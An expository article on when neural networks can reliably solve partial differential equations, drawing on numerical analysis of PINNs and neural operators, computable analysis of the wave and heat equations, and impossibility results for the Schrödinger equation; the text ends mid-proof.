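# When can neural networks reliably solve partial differential equations? Limits from computability, complexity and learning theory

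## What does it mean for a neural network to solve a PDE reliably?

A partial differential equation (PDE) relates an unknown function of several variables to its rates of change. PDEs describe how heat spreads, waves travel, fluids flow and quantum particles evolve. Very few have solutions that can be written as a formula, so computers have to approximate the solutions of the rest. Standard methods, such as finite differences and finite elements, divide the region into a grid or mesh and approximate the unknown function on it.

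Researchers first tried neural networks on PDEs in the 1990s, and interest has grown very fast since 2017. In their University of Bath lecture notes, *Scientific Machine Learning*, Budd and Roberts (2026) describe neural weather models that beat a leading physics-based forecast over ten days, on a suitable measure of error, but do poorly on rainfall. They also note that neural solvers have no general guarantee comparable to Céa's lemma, which ensures that a finite element solution is, up to a constant factor, as good as the best approximation the mesh allows.

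### Heat in a rod

Picture a thin rod of length $\pi$ whose two ends sit in ice, at temperature zero. Let $u(x,t)$ be the temperature at position $x$ and time $t$. In suitable units it obeys the heat equation

$$u_t = u_{xx},$$

where $u_t$ is the rate of change in time and $u_{xx}$ is the second derivative along the rod. A spot warms when its neighbours are on average hotter than it is, and cools when they are colder. The equation alone has many solutions. To pick out one of them, a user must add initial data, $u(x,0)=g(x)$, and boundary data, here $u(0,t)=u(\pi,t)=0$.

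If the starting temperature is $g(x)=\sin x$, the solution is $u(x,t)=e^{-t}\sin x$. Differentiating it once in $t$ or twice in $x$ gives $-e^{-t}\sin x$, and it satisfies the boundary and initial conditions. A starting temperature of $\sin nx$ gives the solution $e^{-n^2t}\sin nx$, so fine ripples decay much faster than broad ones. By time 0.1, $\sin x$ has lost about a tenth of its height, while $\sin 10x$ has shrunk to about 0.00005 of its original height.

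A problem is well-posed if it has exactly one solution and that solution changes only a little when the data change a little. To say how small a change is, we need a norm, which measures the size of a function. Three norms matter here. The maximum norm of a function is its largest absolute value. The $L^2$ norm is the square root of the integral of the function's square, so it is a kind of overall average. The energy norm, one of a family called Sobolev norms, also includes the derivative: $\left(\int v^2+v_x^2\,dx\right)^{1/2}$.

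These norms can give very different values for the same function. On the rod, the ripple $w(x)=0.001\sin 1000x$ has a maximum norm of 0.001 and an $L^2$ norm of about 0.00125. But its derivative is $\cos 1000x$, so its energy norm is about 1.25, a thousand times its $L^2$ norm. A spike of height 1 and width one millionth has a maximum norm of 1 but an $L^2$ norm of at most 0.001. An error of 0.1 per cent therefore means little unless the norm is stated.

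The ripple also has a large effect on the residual, which is what remains after substituting a candidate solution into the equation and its initial and boundary conditions. The true solution has zero residual. The candidate $v=e^{-t}\sin x+0.001\sin 1000x$ is never wrong by more than 0.001, but its residual in the equation, $v_t-v_{xx}$, is $1000\sin 1000x$. De Ryck and Mishra (2024), in their review *Numerical analysis of physics-informed neural networks and related models*, note that a neural network close to the solution in the maximum norm may also oscillate so much that its residual is large.

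Norms let us state the well-posedness of the heat equation precisely. Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025) derive a well-posedness estimate with explicit constants in *Trustworthy AI in numerics*. For this rod, their estimate implies that if two starting temperatures differ by $\delta$ in the $L^2$ norm, the two solutions differ by at most $\delta$ in that norm at every later time.

Solving backwards in time destroys this property. Suppose an engineer measures the temperature at time 0.1 and wants the starting temperature. A measurement error of the shape $\sin 10x$ and size 0.00005 becomes an error of about 1 at the start, and finer ripples are magnified much more. This sensitivity is part of the problem itself, so a better solver, neural or otherwise, does not remove it without extra information about the starting temperature.

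### Two kinds of neural solver

A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a vector, and applies a fixed function such as $\tanh$ to every entry. The entries of the matrices and vectors are the parameters, usually written $\theta$. Training adjusts $\theta$, typically in many small downhill steps, to minimize a chosen quantity called the loss.

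In a physics-informed neural network (PINN) the network is itself the candidate solution. It takes in a point $(x,t)$ and returns a number $u_\theta(x,t)$, and the loss measures its residual. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, gave the method its name and its modern form. For the rod with the sine-shaped start, the loss is

$$J(\theta)=\frac1{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\partial_t u_\theta-\partial_{xx}u_\theta\big)^2(x_i,t_i)+\frac{\lambda_b}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(u_\theta(0,t_j)^2+u_\theta(\pi,t_j)^2\big)+\frac{\lambda_0}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(u_\theta(x_k,0)-\sin x_k\big)^2 .$$

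The first sum measures how closely the network satisfies the equation at $N$ collocation points inside the region. The other two measure how closely it matches the boundary data and the initial data, with weights $\lambda_b$ and $\lambda_0$ that the user sets. Software computes the network's derivatives exactly, up to rounding, by applying the chain rule layer by layer. The values $\sin x_k$ are part of the problem's data, so the method needs no solved examples. Some users drop the boundary term by multiplying the network by a factor such as $x(\pi-x)$, which makes its output zero at both ends.

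Raissi and colleagues tested the method on Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow whose solution develops a sharp internal layer. Using 3,021 parameters, 100 points for the initial and boundary data and 10,000 collocation points, the network reached a relative $L^2$ error of 0.067 per cent after about a minute of training on one graphics card. The trained network solves only that one problem, and a different initial condition generally requires training again.

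A neural operator avoids that repetition. It takes in the data of the PDE, for instance a whole starting temperature $u_0$, and returns the corresponding solution at a later time $T$. Someone first has to solve the equation for many starts $u_0^1,\dots,u_0^N$ with a conventional method. Training then minimises the mismatch

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|u_T^i-\mathcal N_\theta(u_0^i)\big\|,$$

where $\mathcal N_\theta$ is the network. A computer cannot hold a whole function, so the network reads $u_0$ through a finite list of numbers. A DeepONet, one common design, reads the values of $u_0$ at fixed points called sensors. A Fourier neural operator, another, works with a limited number of the function's waves. The heat equation shows why waves are a natural choice. On a periodic version of the rod, the exact map from start to finish multiplies the $n$th wave by $e^{-n^2T}$ and does nothing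 else. Once trained, an operator answers a new question very quickly, but Budd and Roberts warn that its accuracy generally holds only for inputs close to the training data.

### Where the error comes from

De Ryck and Mishra split the error of a trained PINN into parts. Write $\mathcal E_G(\theta)$ for the square root of the ideal loss, with integrals over the whole region, and $\mathcal E_T(\theta)$ for the square root of the loss that the computer evaluates, at finitely many points. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that training delivers and $\hat\theta$ the parameters of some good network of the same shape. Then

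$$\|u-u_{\theta^*}\|\le C\Big(\underbrace{\mathcal E_G(\hat\theta)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{2\sup_\theta|\mathcal E_T(\theta)-\mathcal E_G(\theta)|}_{\text{sampling}}+\underbrace{\mathcal E_T(\theta^*)-\mathcal E_T(\hat\theta)}_{\text{optimisation}}\Big)^{\alpha}.$$

The constants $C$ and $\alpha$ depend mainly on the PDE. They exist when a small residual guarantees a small error, which is a quantitative form of well-posedness. Without them, a small loss is not evidence that the solution is accurate.

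Approximation error measures how closely a network of a given size can represent the solution. A network with a single $\tanh$ unit cannot closely approximate $e^{-t}\sin x$, however long it trains. A larger network can, and a separate body of theorems addresses how large it must be.

Sampling error arises because the loss covers finitely many points. Suppose all the collocation and initial points lie at the positions $x_j=j\pi/1000$, for $j=0,\dots,1000$, at any times. The candidate $v=e^{-t}\sin x+\sin 1000x$ has residual $10^6\sin 1000x$ inside the region, which vanishes at every $x_j$. The initial and boundary terms vanish there too, so the computed loss is exactly zero, although $v$ is wrong by as much as 1. Placing the points randomly makes this particular failure unlikely, but for any finite set of points, some other wrong function has zero loss. The sampling error is small only if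 the networks cannot oscillate too much between the points.

Optimisation error is the gap between what training reaches and the best the network could achieve. The loss is non-convex in $\theta$, so a descent method may stop at a poor local minimum. Raissi and colleagues acknowledged that no theory guarantees their procedure finds the global minimum, but their experience suggested good accuracy when the PDE is well-posed and the network and the collocation points are sufficient. Their results for Burgers' equation were uneven, however. With 100 data points, increasing the number of collocation points from 2,000 to 4,000 raised the error from 6.6 to 27 per cent, and the error fell below 1 per cent only with 6,000 or more. More points should reduce sampling error, so training is the more likely cause. Budd and Roberts judge that optimisation error often dominates in practice, and that it is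 the part nobody has a bound for.

A low loss also does not mean that training has come near the best network. In any minimisation, a point whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum need not be within $\varepsilon$ of a minimiser, a distinction that Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) stress in *The extended Smale's 9th problem*. If the loss is nearly flat along a long valley, the two points can be far apart.

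The same three parts appear for a neural operator, but the samples are now whole functions. The training set contains finitely many of the infinitely many possible starting temperature profiles, and the error on a new profile depends on whether the set included similar ones.

### What counts as reliable

We call a method reliable if, for an error $\varepsilon$ that the user chooses in a stated norm, it returns an answer within $\varepsilon$ of the true solution and gives grounds for knowing that it has done so. Haugen and colleagues use "trustworthy" to mean nearly the same thing, that the approximation is guaranteed to lie within $\varepsilon$ of the true solution in a metric fixed beforehand.

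The definition is strict because it requires grounds for trusting the answer. Raissi and colleagues could report an error of 0.067 per cent because Burgers' equation with their data has a known exact solution to compare against. An engineer with a new problem has no such solution. Success on test problems is evidence that a method tends to work, but it does not show that the answer to the new problem is within $\varepsilon$.

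### What an algorithm can compute

Some PDE problems cannot be solved by any algorithm, and stating this precisely requires a definition of computing with real numbers. The usual model of a computer is the Turing machine. *Arithmetic Complexity of Solutions of the Dirichlet Problem (2026)* describes it as a machine whose inputs and outputs are rational numbers (fractions), with no limit on storage, energy or running time. Saying that no Turing machine can solve a problem is therefore a much stronger claim than saying that solving it takes too long.

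A real number is computable if a single program, given any integer $M$, outputs a fraction within $2^{-M}$ of it. $\tfrac13$, $\sqrt2$ and $\pi$ are all computable, but most real numbers are not, because there are only countably many programs and uncountably many reals. Braverman and Cook (2008), in *Computing over the Reals*, give a specific example. They number all the polynomial equations with integer coefficients and add up $4^{-n}$ over every $n$ whose equation has an integer solution. A program that computed this sum to any accuracy could be used to decide which of these equations have integer solutions, and a well-known theorem shows that no algorithm can do that.

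A function $f$ is computable if a single algorithm can approximate $f(x)$ to any accuracy the user names. The algorithm works out how accurately it needs $x$, receives $x$ to that accuracy, and returns a fraction within the requested error of $f(x)$. Braverman and Cook give the example of $e^x$ for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. To compute $e^x$ to within $2^{-10}$, about 0.001, it is enough to know $x$ to within $2^{-14}$ and add eleven terms of the series $1+x+\tfrac{x^2}{2}+\tfrac{x^3}{6}+\cdots$ with careful rounding.

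This way of receiving $x$ is called approximate input, because the algorithm can read $x$ to any finite precision but never in full. This is normal in scientific computing. Bastounis and colleagues point out that even $\tfrac13$ has no exact form in the binary arithmetic of standard software. In their model, the algorithm must also succeed whichever valid approximations it receives.

When an algorithm receives only approximate input, the simplest kind of impossibility proof is the finite-information argument. An algorithm that stops has read finitely many digits or samples, so it gives the same answer to every input that agrees with what it read. For example, suppose an algorithm is meant to compute the step function, which is 0 for negative $x$ and 1 otherwise. If the input is $x=0$ and every approximation it receives is 0, it stops after some finest request, say for $x$ to within $2^{-m}$.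 Those approximations are also valid for $x=-2^{-(m+1)}$, so the algorithm gives both inputs the same answer. The correct answers are 1 and 0, so it is wrong by at least $\tfrac12$ on one of them.

The same reasoning shows that every computable function is continuous, which is one reason well-posedness matters for computation as well as for physics. But not every continuous function is computable. For example, a constant function whose value is an uncomputable number is continuous, but no algorithm computes it.

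When the input is a function, samples take the place of digits. Papageorgiou and Traub (2018), in *Qubit Complexity of Continuous Problems*, use the integral of $f$ from 0 to 1 as their example. If we know only that $f$ has an integral, no number of samples guarantees any accuracy, since $f$ can do anything between them. Suppose we also know that the slope of $f$ stays between $-1$ and $1$. If all $n$ samples are zero, $f$ could still be a row of small tents rising between the sample points, or the negative of that row. The review *The power of random information for numerical approximation and integration* (2022) calls such a function a fooling function, because no algorithm that uses only these samples can tell it from its negative. Even with the best choice of sample points, the tents enclose an area of $1/(4n)$, so any answer is wrong by at least that much for one of the two functions.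 Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.001 therefore takes at least 250 samples, however the algorithm processes them.

*Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails (2024)* defines a "general algorithm" as any procedure whose output depends only on finitely many pieces of information, where the choice of each piece may depend on earlier ones. The definition doesn't limit the computation done with that information, so limits on general algorithms also apply to neural networks of any size on any hardware. Suppose a neural operator for the rod reads the starting temperature at the six points $0,\pi/5,\dots,\pi$. The starting temperatures $\sin x$ and $\sin x+\sin 5x$ have identical values there, so the operator returns the same function for both. At time 0.01 the true solutions differ by as much as $e^{-0.25}\approx0.78$, so the operator is wrong by at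 least 0.39 somewhere on one of them. At time 1 they differ by only about $10^{-11}$, so the information missing from the six readings hardly matters. How much information is enough depends on the equation, the time and what is assumed about the data.

### Five claims that are easy to confuse

Fix a PDE, its data, a norm and an error $\varepsilon$. These statements sound alike:

- a network within $\varepsilon$ of the solution exists;
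- an algorithm that reads the data to any finite precision can compute such a network;
- an algorithm can do so at reasonable cost;
- training on a realistic number of solved examples produces such a network;
- given a particular network, someone can check that it lies within $\varepsilon$.

The existence of an accurate network is the easiest guarantee to prove but the weakest, because the proof may give no method for finding the network's parameters. Haugen and colleagues cite results in which the best network provably exists but no algorithm can compute it reliably, because the training problem's input is only approximate and the error cannot be reduced below a certain level.

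A problem that is computable in principle may also take too much computation to be practical. Braverman and Cook count elementary operations on bits and call a computation polynomial-time if the count grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of correct digits. The function $e^x$ easily meets this standard. The number of variables can matter even more than the number of digits. A grid with 100 points along each axis has 100 points in one dimension, a million in three and $10^{20}$ in ten. Papageorgiou and Traub note that for many problems in several variables, the worst-case amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables, whatever the algorithm. Researchers call this the curse of dimensionality, and much of the appeal of neural solvers is the hope of escaping it.

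Learning from examples can fail where direct computation from the equation succeeds, because the examples may leave out important behaviour. Budd and Roberts give the equation $u_t=u_{xx}+u^2$, whose solution becomes infinite in finite time if the initial condition is large enough. An operator trained only on smaller initial conditions will not predict the singularity, because all the solutions in its training data are well-behaved.

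Unlike the rest, checking concerns the answer and not the method. A network trained without any supporting theory may still pass a rigorous check, and a network can be accurate even when nobody can prove it. For some equations, including the heat equation, an inequality turns a computed residual into a proven bound on the error. Haugen and colleagues build their verification algorithms on such inequalities, so the algorithms can accept a network regardless of how it was trained. The proven bound is often well above the true error, so a network that fails the check may still be accurate.

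## Can a simple equation with computable data have an uncomputable solution?

Heat in a rod is a kind problem. A small change in the starting temperature makes a small change later on, and a computer can get as close to the solution as the user likes. The wave equation, which describes sound in still air among other things, looks no harder. For a wave of amplitude $u$ in three-dimensional space it reads

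$$u_{tt}=\Delta u,\qquad u(x,0)=f(x),\qquad u_t(x,0)=0,$$

where $\Delta u$ is the sum of the second derivatives in the three directions and the units make waves travel at speed 1. The wave starts at rest with the shape $f$. If $f$ has continuous first derivatives, there is exactly one continuous solution. Yet Pour-El and Richards (1981), in *The wave equation with computable initial data*, proved that for some computable $f$ the wave at a later time is not a computable function. No program, however slow, can approximate it everywhere to any accuracy the user names.

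### Focusing turns slope into height

Kirchhoff's formula gives the solution explicitly. The amplitude at a point $x$ and time $t$ is the derivative, with respect to $t$, of $t$ times the average of $f$ over the sphere of radius $t$ around $x$.

Suppose that $f$ depends only on the distance $r$ from some centre. Then $f$ has the same value $f(t)$ all over the sphere of radius $t$ around that centre, so the average is $f(t)$ and the amplitude at the centre is

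$$u(0,t)=\frac{d}{dt}\big(t\,f(t)\big)=f(t)+t\,f'(t).$$

The wave's height at the centre therefore depends on the slope of the starting shape. The wave reaches the centre from all directions at once, and this focusing turns steepness into height.

Suppose we add a small ripple, $10^{-6}\sin\!\big(10^6(r-1)\big)$, to the starting shape in a shell around $r=1$ and fade it out smoothly on both sides. The ripple is never higher than one millionth, but its slope at $r=1$ is 1, so it changes the amplitude at the centre at time 1 by $0+1\cdot1=1$. A ripple of the same height with a frequency of one billion would change it by 1,000. So however small the initial error is in the maximum norm, the error at the centre can be arbitrarily large.

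This does not happen for a wave on a string, which is one-dimensional. If the string is released from rest with initial shape $f$, the solution is $u(x,t)=\tfrac12\big(f(x+t)+f(x-t)\big)$. This formula averages two values of $f$ and does not involve its slope, so an error in $f$ never grows.

### How to hide an uncomputable number in a slope

The ripple already shows, by the finite-information argument, that no single algorithm can find the centre value for every start that it reads to finite precision. The 1981 result is stronger, as Hertling notes of the general theorem behind it in *Computable Analysis via Representations*. The result concerns one fixed start, and even a program written for that start alone, with any finite list of facts about it built in, will still fail.

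The extra ingredient is a computable function whose derivative is uncomputable. Myhill published one in 1971. A simple version uses the uncomputable number of Braverman and Cook, the sum $s$ of $4^{-n}$ over every $n$ for which the $n$th polynomial equation has an integer solution. A program can search all the equations for integer solutions and print $n$ when it first finds a solution to the $n$th equation. Call the printed numbers $a_1,a_2,\dots$, so that $s=\sum_k 4^{-a_k}$. The partial sums increase towards $s$, but no program can compute how far they are from it, because the search may take arbitrarily long to find a solution to an early equation, which adds a large term to the sum.

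Now take a smooth computable function $b$ with $b(z)=z$ near $z=0$, $b(z)=0$ for $|z|\ge1$, and values between $-1$ and $1$. Define

$$f(r)=\sum_{k\ge1}4^{-a_k}\,2^{-k}\,b\big(2^k(r-1)\big).$$

The $k$th term is a small wiggle around $r=1$ with height at most $2^{-k}$, so the terms after the $N$th add up to at most $2^{-N}$. A program can therefore work out how many terms it needs for a given accuracy, which makes $f$ computable. The slope of the $k$th term at $r=1$ is $4^{-a_k}$, and no program can work out how fast these slopes shrink. For example, if the search prints 3 as its millionth number, that term changes $f$ by at most $2^{-1000000}$ but changes the slope at $r=1$ by $\tfrac1{64}$. The slopes add up to $f'(1)=s$, and since $f(1)=0$, the wave has amplitude $s$ at the centre at time 1.

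Boche and Pohl (2022) build the same type of construction from sums of sine waves in *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability*. Their starting shape is zero outside a shell between the radii $\pi$ and $3\pi$, and the value at the centre is uncomputable at time $2\pi$.

If a computable initial condition has a continuous second derivative, its first derivative is computable, as Pour-El and Richards show in the chapter *Further Topics in Computable Analysis* of their book *Computability in Analysis and Physics* (2017). If the second derivative exists but is not continuous, the first derivative may be uncomputable. The difference comes from having a bound on the second derivative. When $|f''|\le K$, the quotient $\big(f(r+h)-f(r)\big)/h$ lies within $Kh/2$ of $f'(r)$, so a program that contains $K$ can work out how small to make $h$. On a bounded interval,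 a continuous second derivative always has such a bound, so the program exists, but writing it requires finding a valid $K$.

### Bounded and unbounded operators

The wave example is one case of a general criterion for linear operators. Pour-El and Richards published an early version in *Noncomputability in analysis and physics* (1983). A linear operator turns one function into another and preserves sums and constant multiples. Differentiation is a linear operator, and so is the map from a wave's starting shape to its shape at time 1.

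$X$ and $Y$ are Banach spaces, meaning collections of functions with a norm in which every sequence whose terms eventually become arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the collection. An element is computable if a program, given any $N$, produces a simple function, such as a polynomial with rational coefficients, within $2^{-N}$ of it in the norm. The operator $T$ maps some or all elements of $X$ to elements of $Y$ and must satisfy two conditions.

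- $T$ is closed: if inputs $x_n$ converge to $x$ and the outputs $Tx_n$ converge to $y$, then $T$ is defined at $x$ and $Tx=y$.
- $T$ acts computably on some basic functions $e_1,e_2,\dots$, such as sine waves. Finite combinations of them come as close as we like to every element of $X$, and one program computes all the outputs $Te_n$.

Under these conditions $T$ takes every computable element of its domain to a computable element if and only if $T$ is bounded, meaning that some constant $C$ satisfies $\|Tx\|\le C\|x\|$ for every $x$ in the domain. The book's chapter *The First Main Theorem and Its Applications* (2017) stresses that boundedness is an ordinary mathematical fact that doesn't involve programs. All the basic operators of analysis and physics are closed, so in practice a user mostly has to check whether the operator can magnify an error without limit.

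The proof is short when $T$ is bounded. A combination of basic functions within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ gives an output within $C\varepsilon$ of $Tx$, and a program can compute that output. If $T$ is unbounded, there are arbitrarily small inputs whose outputs have size 1. We can use these inputs in place of the wiggles. A sum of them weighted by $4^{-a_k}$ is computable and has an uncomputable image.

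Differentiation is unbounded in the maximum norm, since $\sin nx$ has maximum 1 and its derivative has maximum $n$. Solving the three-dimensional wave equation is also unbounded in that norm. Solving the heat equation is bounded, because the temperature never rises above its starting maximum. According to Pour-El's handbook survey, *The Structure of Computability in Analysis and Physical Theory*, this difference is why waves can evolve uncomputably from computable initial data, while heat always dissipates computably.

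By contrast, solving the heat equation backwards in time can turn computable data into an uncomputable solution. Recovering the rod's temperature at time 0 from its temperature at time 0.1 multiplies the $n$th sine wave by $e^{0.1n^2}$, which grows without bound as $n$ increases. By the theorem, some computable temperature profile at time 0.1 comes from a starting profile that no program can compute in the $L^2$ norm.

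### The same wave in two norms

A sceptic could object that the wave built from wiggles goes wrong at only one point. For this wave that is true. At time 1 and at a distance $r$ between 0 and 1 from the centre, its amplitude is

$$\frac{(1+r)f(1+r)-(1-r)f(1-r)}{2r},$$

which contains no slope, so a program can compute it at any given computable distance. But Pour-El and Zhong (1997), in *The Wave Equation with Computable Initial Data Whose Unique Solution Is Nowhere Computable*, closed this way out. They showed that a wave with computable initial data can be uncomputable in every neighbourhood of every point of a bounded region of space and time. Moving to a smaller patch of that region does not help.

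The more serious reply is that the result depends on the norm. Any starting shape is a combination of pure waves, and when the start is at rest, the equation only multiplies each pure wave of frequency $\omega$ by $\cos\omega t$. This factor never exceeds 1 in size, so neither the $L^2$ norm nor the energy norm of an error can grow. The solution operator is therefore bounded in those norms, and the theorem guarantees a computable solution for every start that is computable in the same norm. Pour-El and Richards knew this. *Re: non-computable waves* (Ketland, 2000), a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, sets out the energy-norm theorem from their book and quotes their comment that "the question of whether an operator preserves computability depends upon the norm".

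Weihrauch and Zhong (1999), in *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable*, showed that a single algorithm handles all admissible initial conditions. They gave two versions of this result. In the first, the algorithm receives $f$ and its first derivatives to any accuracy in the maximum norm, and returns the wave in the same norm. The wave has one derivative fewer than $f$ because Kirchhoff's formula contains the slope of $f$. In the second, the algorithm works in Sobolev norms and no smoothness is lost. Hertling states the later form of the theorem, in which the algorithm takes the starting shape, the starting velocity and the time, and returns the wave's shape and velocity at that time.

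Both sides are right, as the wave built from wiggles shows. Its wiggles are steep only in very thin shells, so their energy norms also shrink at a known rate, roughly like $2^{-k/2}$. The initial state is therefore computable in both the energy norm and the maximum norm. The wave at time 1 is computable in the energy norm, although its value at the centre is the uncomputable number $s$. Both can be true because a thin spike in three dimensions has a very small energy norm. For example, a cone-shaped spike of height 1 and radius $10^{-6}$ has an energy norm of about 0.002, so an approximation can have an error that small in the energy norm and still be wrong by 1 at the centre.

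nLab's *computable physics* presents the dispute as a choice between two definitions of computability. The norm looks like the better explanation, since Hertling states the negative and the positive theorems side by side under one definition.

Much of the interest in the example came from physics. The physical Church–Turing hypothesis holds that a digital computer can simulate every physical process to any precision. A real wave with an uncomputable amplitude would refute it, and might even serve as a machine that computes what no digital computer can. *Non-computable waves* (Weihrauch, 2000) considers three ways to produce such a wave. An experimenter cannot prepare the starting wave exactly, since that would take infinitely many measurements. Preparing better and better copies of its amplitude does not help, because the resulting waves at time 1 need not converge. Copies that also match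 its slopes would give waves that do converge, but no program can compute those slopes. With the wiggles, the experimenter would have to know $s$ before starting.

Sun, Zhong and Ziegler (2019), in *Computability of the Solutions to Navier-Stokes Equations via Recursive Approximation*, regard the controversy as resolved by the positive results in Sobolev spaces, where functions are defined by local averages rather than point by point. That seems fair for physics, since real instruments also average over a small region. The results are less useful for finding the peak pressure at a focus, which depends on the maximum norm.

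### Can software flag the bad inputs?

Uncomputable cases would be less of a problem if a solver could recognise them. Packages such as MATLAB already raise an "exit flag" when, for example, a matrix is too ill-conditioned for a reliable answer. Boche and Pohl asked whether a program could do the same for the wave equation by taking a computable initial condition $f$ and reporting whether the amplitude at the centre at time $2\pi$ is a computable number.

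No program can decide whether a given starting condition leads to a computable value. Even a program that halts on exactly the starting conditions that lead to a computable value is impossible, as is one that halts on exactly those that lead to an uncomputable value.

To prove the first case, we multiply a bad start $f$ by a computable number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If $\lambda=0$, the wave is zero everywhere, so its centre value is computable. If $\lambda>0$, the centre value is uncomputable. Suppose some program halted on exactly the starts with computable centre values. We could run it on $\lambda f$ alongside a second program that halts once it finds that $\lambda$ is positive. Exactly one of the two would halt, and that would show whether $\lambda$ is zero. But no algorithm can decide this for every computable number, since a number whose first billion digits are zero may still be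 positive.

For the second case, Boche and Pohl take initial data that gives an uncomputable value at the centre and smooth it by an amount $\rho$. The centre value is computable for every positive $\rho$, but $\rho=0$ leaves the data unchanged, so an algorithm that detects uncomputable values would decide whether $\rho$ is zero.

They also measured how uncomputable these values are, on a scale due to Zheng and Weihrauch. The lowest level contains the computable numbers. The next contains numbers, such as $s$, that a program can approach from below with no way of telling how much is missing. A higher level contains the limits of any computable sequence of fractions, again with no known rate of convergence. The derivative of a computable function with a continuous derivative never lies above this last level, because the quotients $n\big(f(t+\tfrac1n)-f(t)\big)$ converge to it. By the centre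 formula, the same is true of the wave's amplitude at the centre. So a program can produce a sequence of answers that converges to the right one, but in the bad cases no program can determine when the answers are accurate enough to stop.

A program can compute lower bounds that rise towards the steepest slope of such a function. Boche and Pohl prove that when the steepest slope is uncomputable, no program halts on exactly the numbers that exceed it, even a program written for that one function. Such a program would yield upper bounds that shrink towards the steepest slope, and together with the lower bounds they would determine it to any accuracy. Bounds on derivatives therefore have to come from mathematical or physical knowledge about the problem, since software cannot in general compute them from the function's values.

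### Equations with positive results

Many evolution equations have computable solutions, given the right norm or enough prior knowledge. For the Schrödinger equation, which governs quantum particles, Weihrauch reports a proof by Zhong that one algorithm computes the state of a single particle at any time, in the $L^2$ norm, from its initial state and the external force. The square of that norm is the total probability, which the equation keeps constant, so errors in the initial state cannot grow. An algorithm that can only sample the state at points of an unbounded space needs more information, such as how fast the state decays. Pratt (2008), in *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relates to Physics*, cites an earlier result by Baez, who showed in 1983 that the evolution of $n$ particles under electrical attraction and repulsion is computable.

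Selivanova and Selivanov (2017), in *Computing Solution Operators of Boundary-Value Problems for Some Linear Hyperbolic Systems*, treat a broad class of wave-like equations,

$$A\,u_t+\sum_{i=1}^m B_i\,u_{x_i}=0,$$

where $u$ is now a list of functions and the matrices $A$ and $B_i$ are symmetric, with $A$ positive definite. Elastic vibrations, sound and electromagnetic waves all fit this form, and so does the wave equation on a cube under suitable boundary conditions. There is usually no explicit formula like Kirchhoff's, so their algorithm uses an ordinary finite-difference scheme with a proven error bound. To make that bound explicit they require that the first and second derivatives of all the starting shapes stay below a common constant. This condition rules out the fine ripples and wiggles. Their proofs give no reasonable limit on the running time.

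Another way to get a computable solution is to require less of it. *Computability theory of generalized functions* shows that differentiation and the solution of the three-dimensional wave equation are computable for generalized functions, which need not have values at points. For nonlinear equations, the results are often local in time. Sun and colleagues compute the flow of a viscous fluid in a square, in the $L^2$ norm, but only up to a time that their algorithm calculates from the initial velocity and the external force.

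### What the norm means for a neural solver

Suppose a neural operator receives the starting shape to within $10^{-6}$ in the maximum norm and must return the amplitude at the centre at time 1. Two starting shapes that differ by the ripple of height $10^{-6}$ can give the network identical inputs, but their centre values at time 1 differ by 1. The network returns the same number for both, so its error is at least $\tfrac12$ on one of them, regardless of its size or how many solved examples it was trained on.

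Prior knowledge about the starting profile can remove this problem. If the second derivative of every admissible profile lies between $-10$ and 10, two profiles that agree to within $10^{-6}$ have slopes that agree to within about 0.0063, and their centre values agree about as closely. This bound excludes the ripple, whose second derivative reaches a million. Giving the solver readings of the slope would also work. A guarantee for a neural wave solver must therefore specify the norms used to measure both its input data and its error.

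A PINN's loss has the same problem. Suppose a candidate solves the wave equation exactly but starts from the rippled shape. Its residual inside the region is zero and its mean-square error in the initial shape is below $10^{-12}$, so it would pass as a success in almost any training run, but its value at the centre at time 1 is off by 1. Adding the slope of the initial shape to the loss reveals this ripple, because its slope errors fill a whole shell. The added term does not reveal a single wiggle of height and width one millionth, because random sample points almost never land in so thin a shell. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such fine structure, but a small loss does not rule it out.

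The norm used to report the error matters just as much. Raissi and colleagues reported their 0.067 per cent error for Burgers' equation in the $L^2$ norm, a common choice for neural solvers. For a wave, an $L^2$ error of 0.001 means the average amplitude over any ball of radius 0.1 is within 0.016 of the true value, which may be accurate enough for a microphone of that size. But the amplitude at the point where the wave focuses could still be wrong by any amount.

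## When can no algorithm reach a chosen accuracy?

The Schrödinger equation preserves the $L^2$ norm, so it never magnifies an error in the initial state. Even so, Becker and Hansen (2020) proved in *Computing Solutions of Schrödinger Equations on Unbounded Domains* that no algorithm can solve it for every well-behaved initial state on an unbounded line, because finitely many readings of a state cannot rule out that a significant part of it lies far from where they were taken.

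### The problem and the theorem

A complex-valued function $\psi(x,t)$ describes the particle, and $|\psi(x,t)|^2$ is the probability density of finding it at $x$ at time $t$. In suitable units it obeys

$$i\,\psi_t=-\Delta\psi+V\psi,\qquad \psi(x,0)=\varphi_0(x),$$

where the potential $V$ represents the forces. An algorithm may ask for the value of $\varphi_0$ at any point with rational coordinates, and for the value of $V$ at any such point and time. Given an error $\varepsilon$, it must stop and return a function within $\varepsilon$ of $\psi(\cdot,T)$ in the $L^2$ norm.

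The impossibility theorem holds even for a particle on a line with no forces ($V=0$). Fix a time $T$, an interval $O$, a constant $C$ and a number $\rho\ge0$. The inputs are all computable states $\varphi_0$ with $L^2$ norm at most $C$ that lie in the domain of $S^\rho$, where $S=-\frac{d^2}{dx^2}+x^2$. Roughly, lying in this domain means that $\varphi_0$ has $2\rho$ square-integrable derivatives and remains square-integrable after multiplication by $|x|^{2\rho}$. For all sufficiently small $\varepsilon$, no algorithm returns a function within $\varepsilon$ of the solution on $O$ for every such input.

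So no algorithm can reach a chosen accuracy, even on one short interval and even if every state is very smooth and decays very fast. The class sets no common limit on how far away a state may be or how fast it may move.

### A fast particle from far away

The proof is a finite-information argument. Here it is for $T=1$, $O=(-1,1)$ and $C=1$, with two slips in the printed formulas corrected.

When the algorithm runs on the zero state, the true solution is zero, so the output $f$ must be within $\varepsilon$ of zero on $O$. The algorithm reads finitely many points before it stops, so they all lie in some interval $[-K,K]$, say with $K=1000$.

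Now choose a solution that is large on $O$ at time 1. A suitable one is the wave packet

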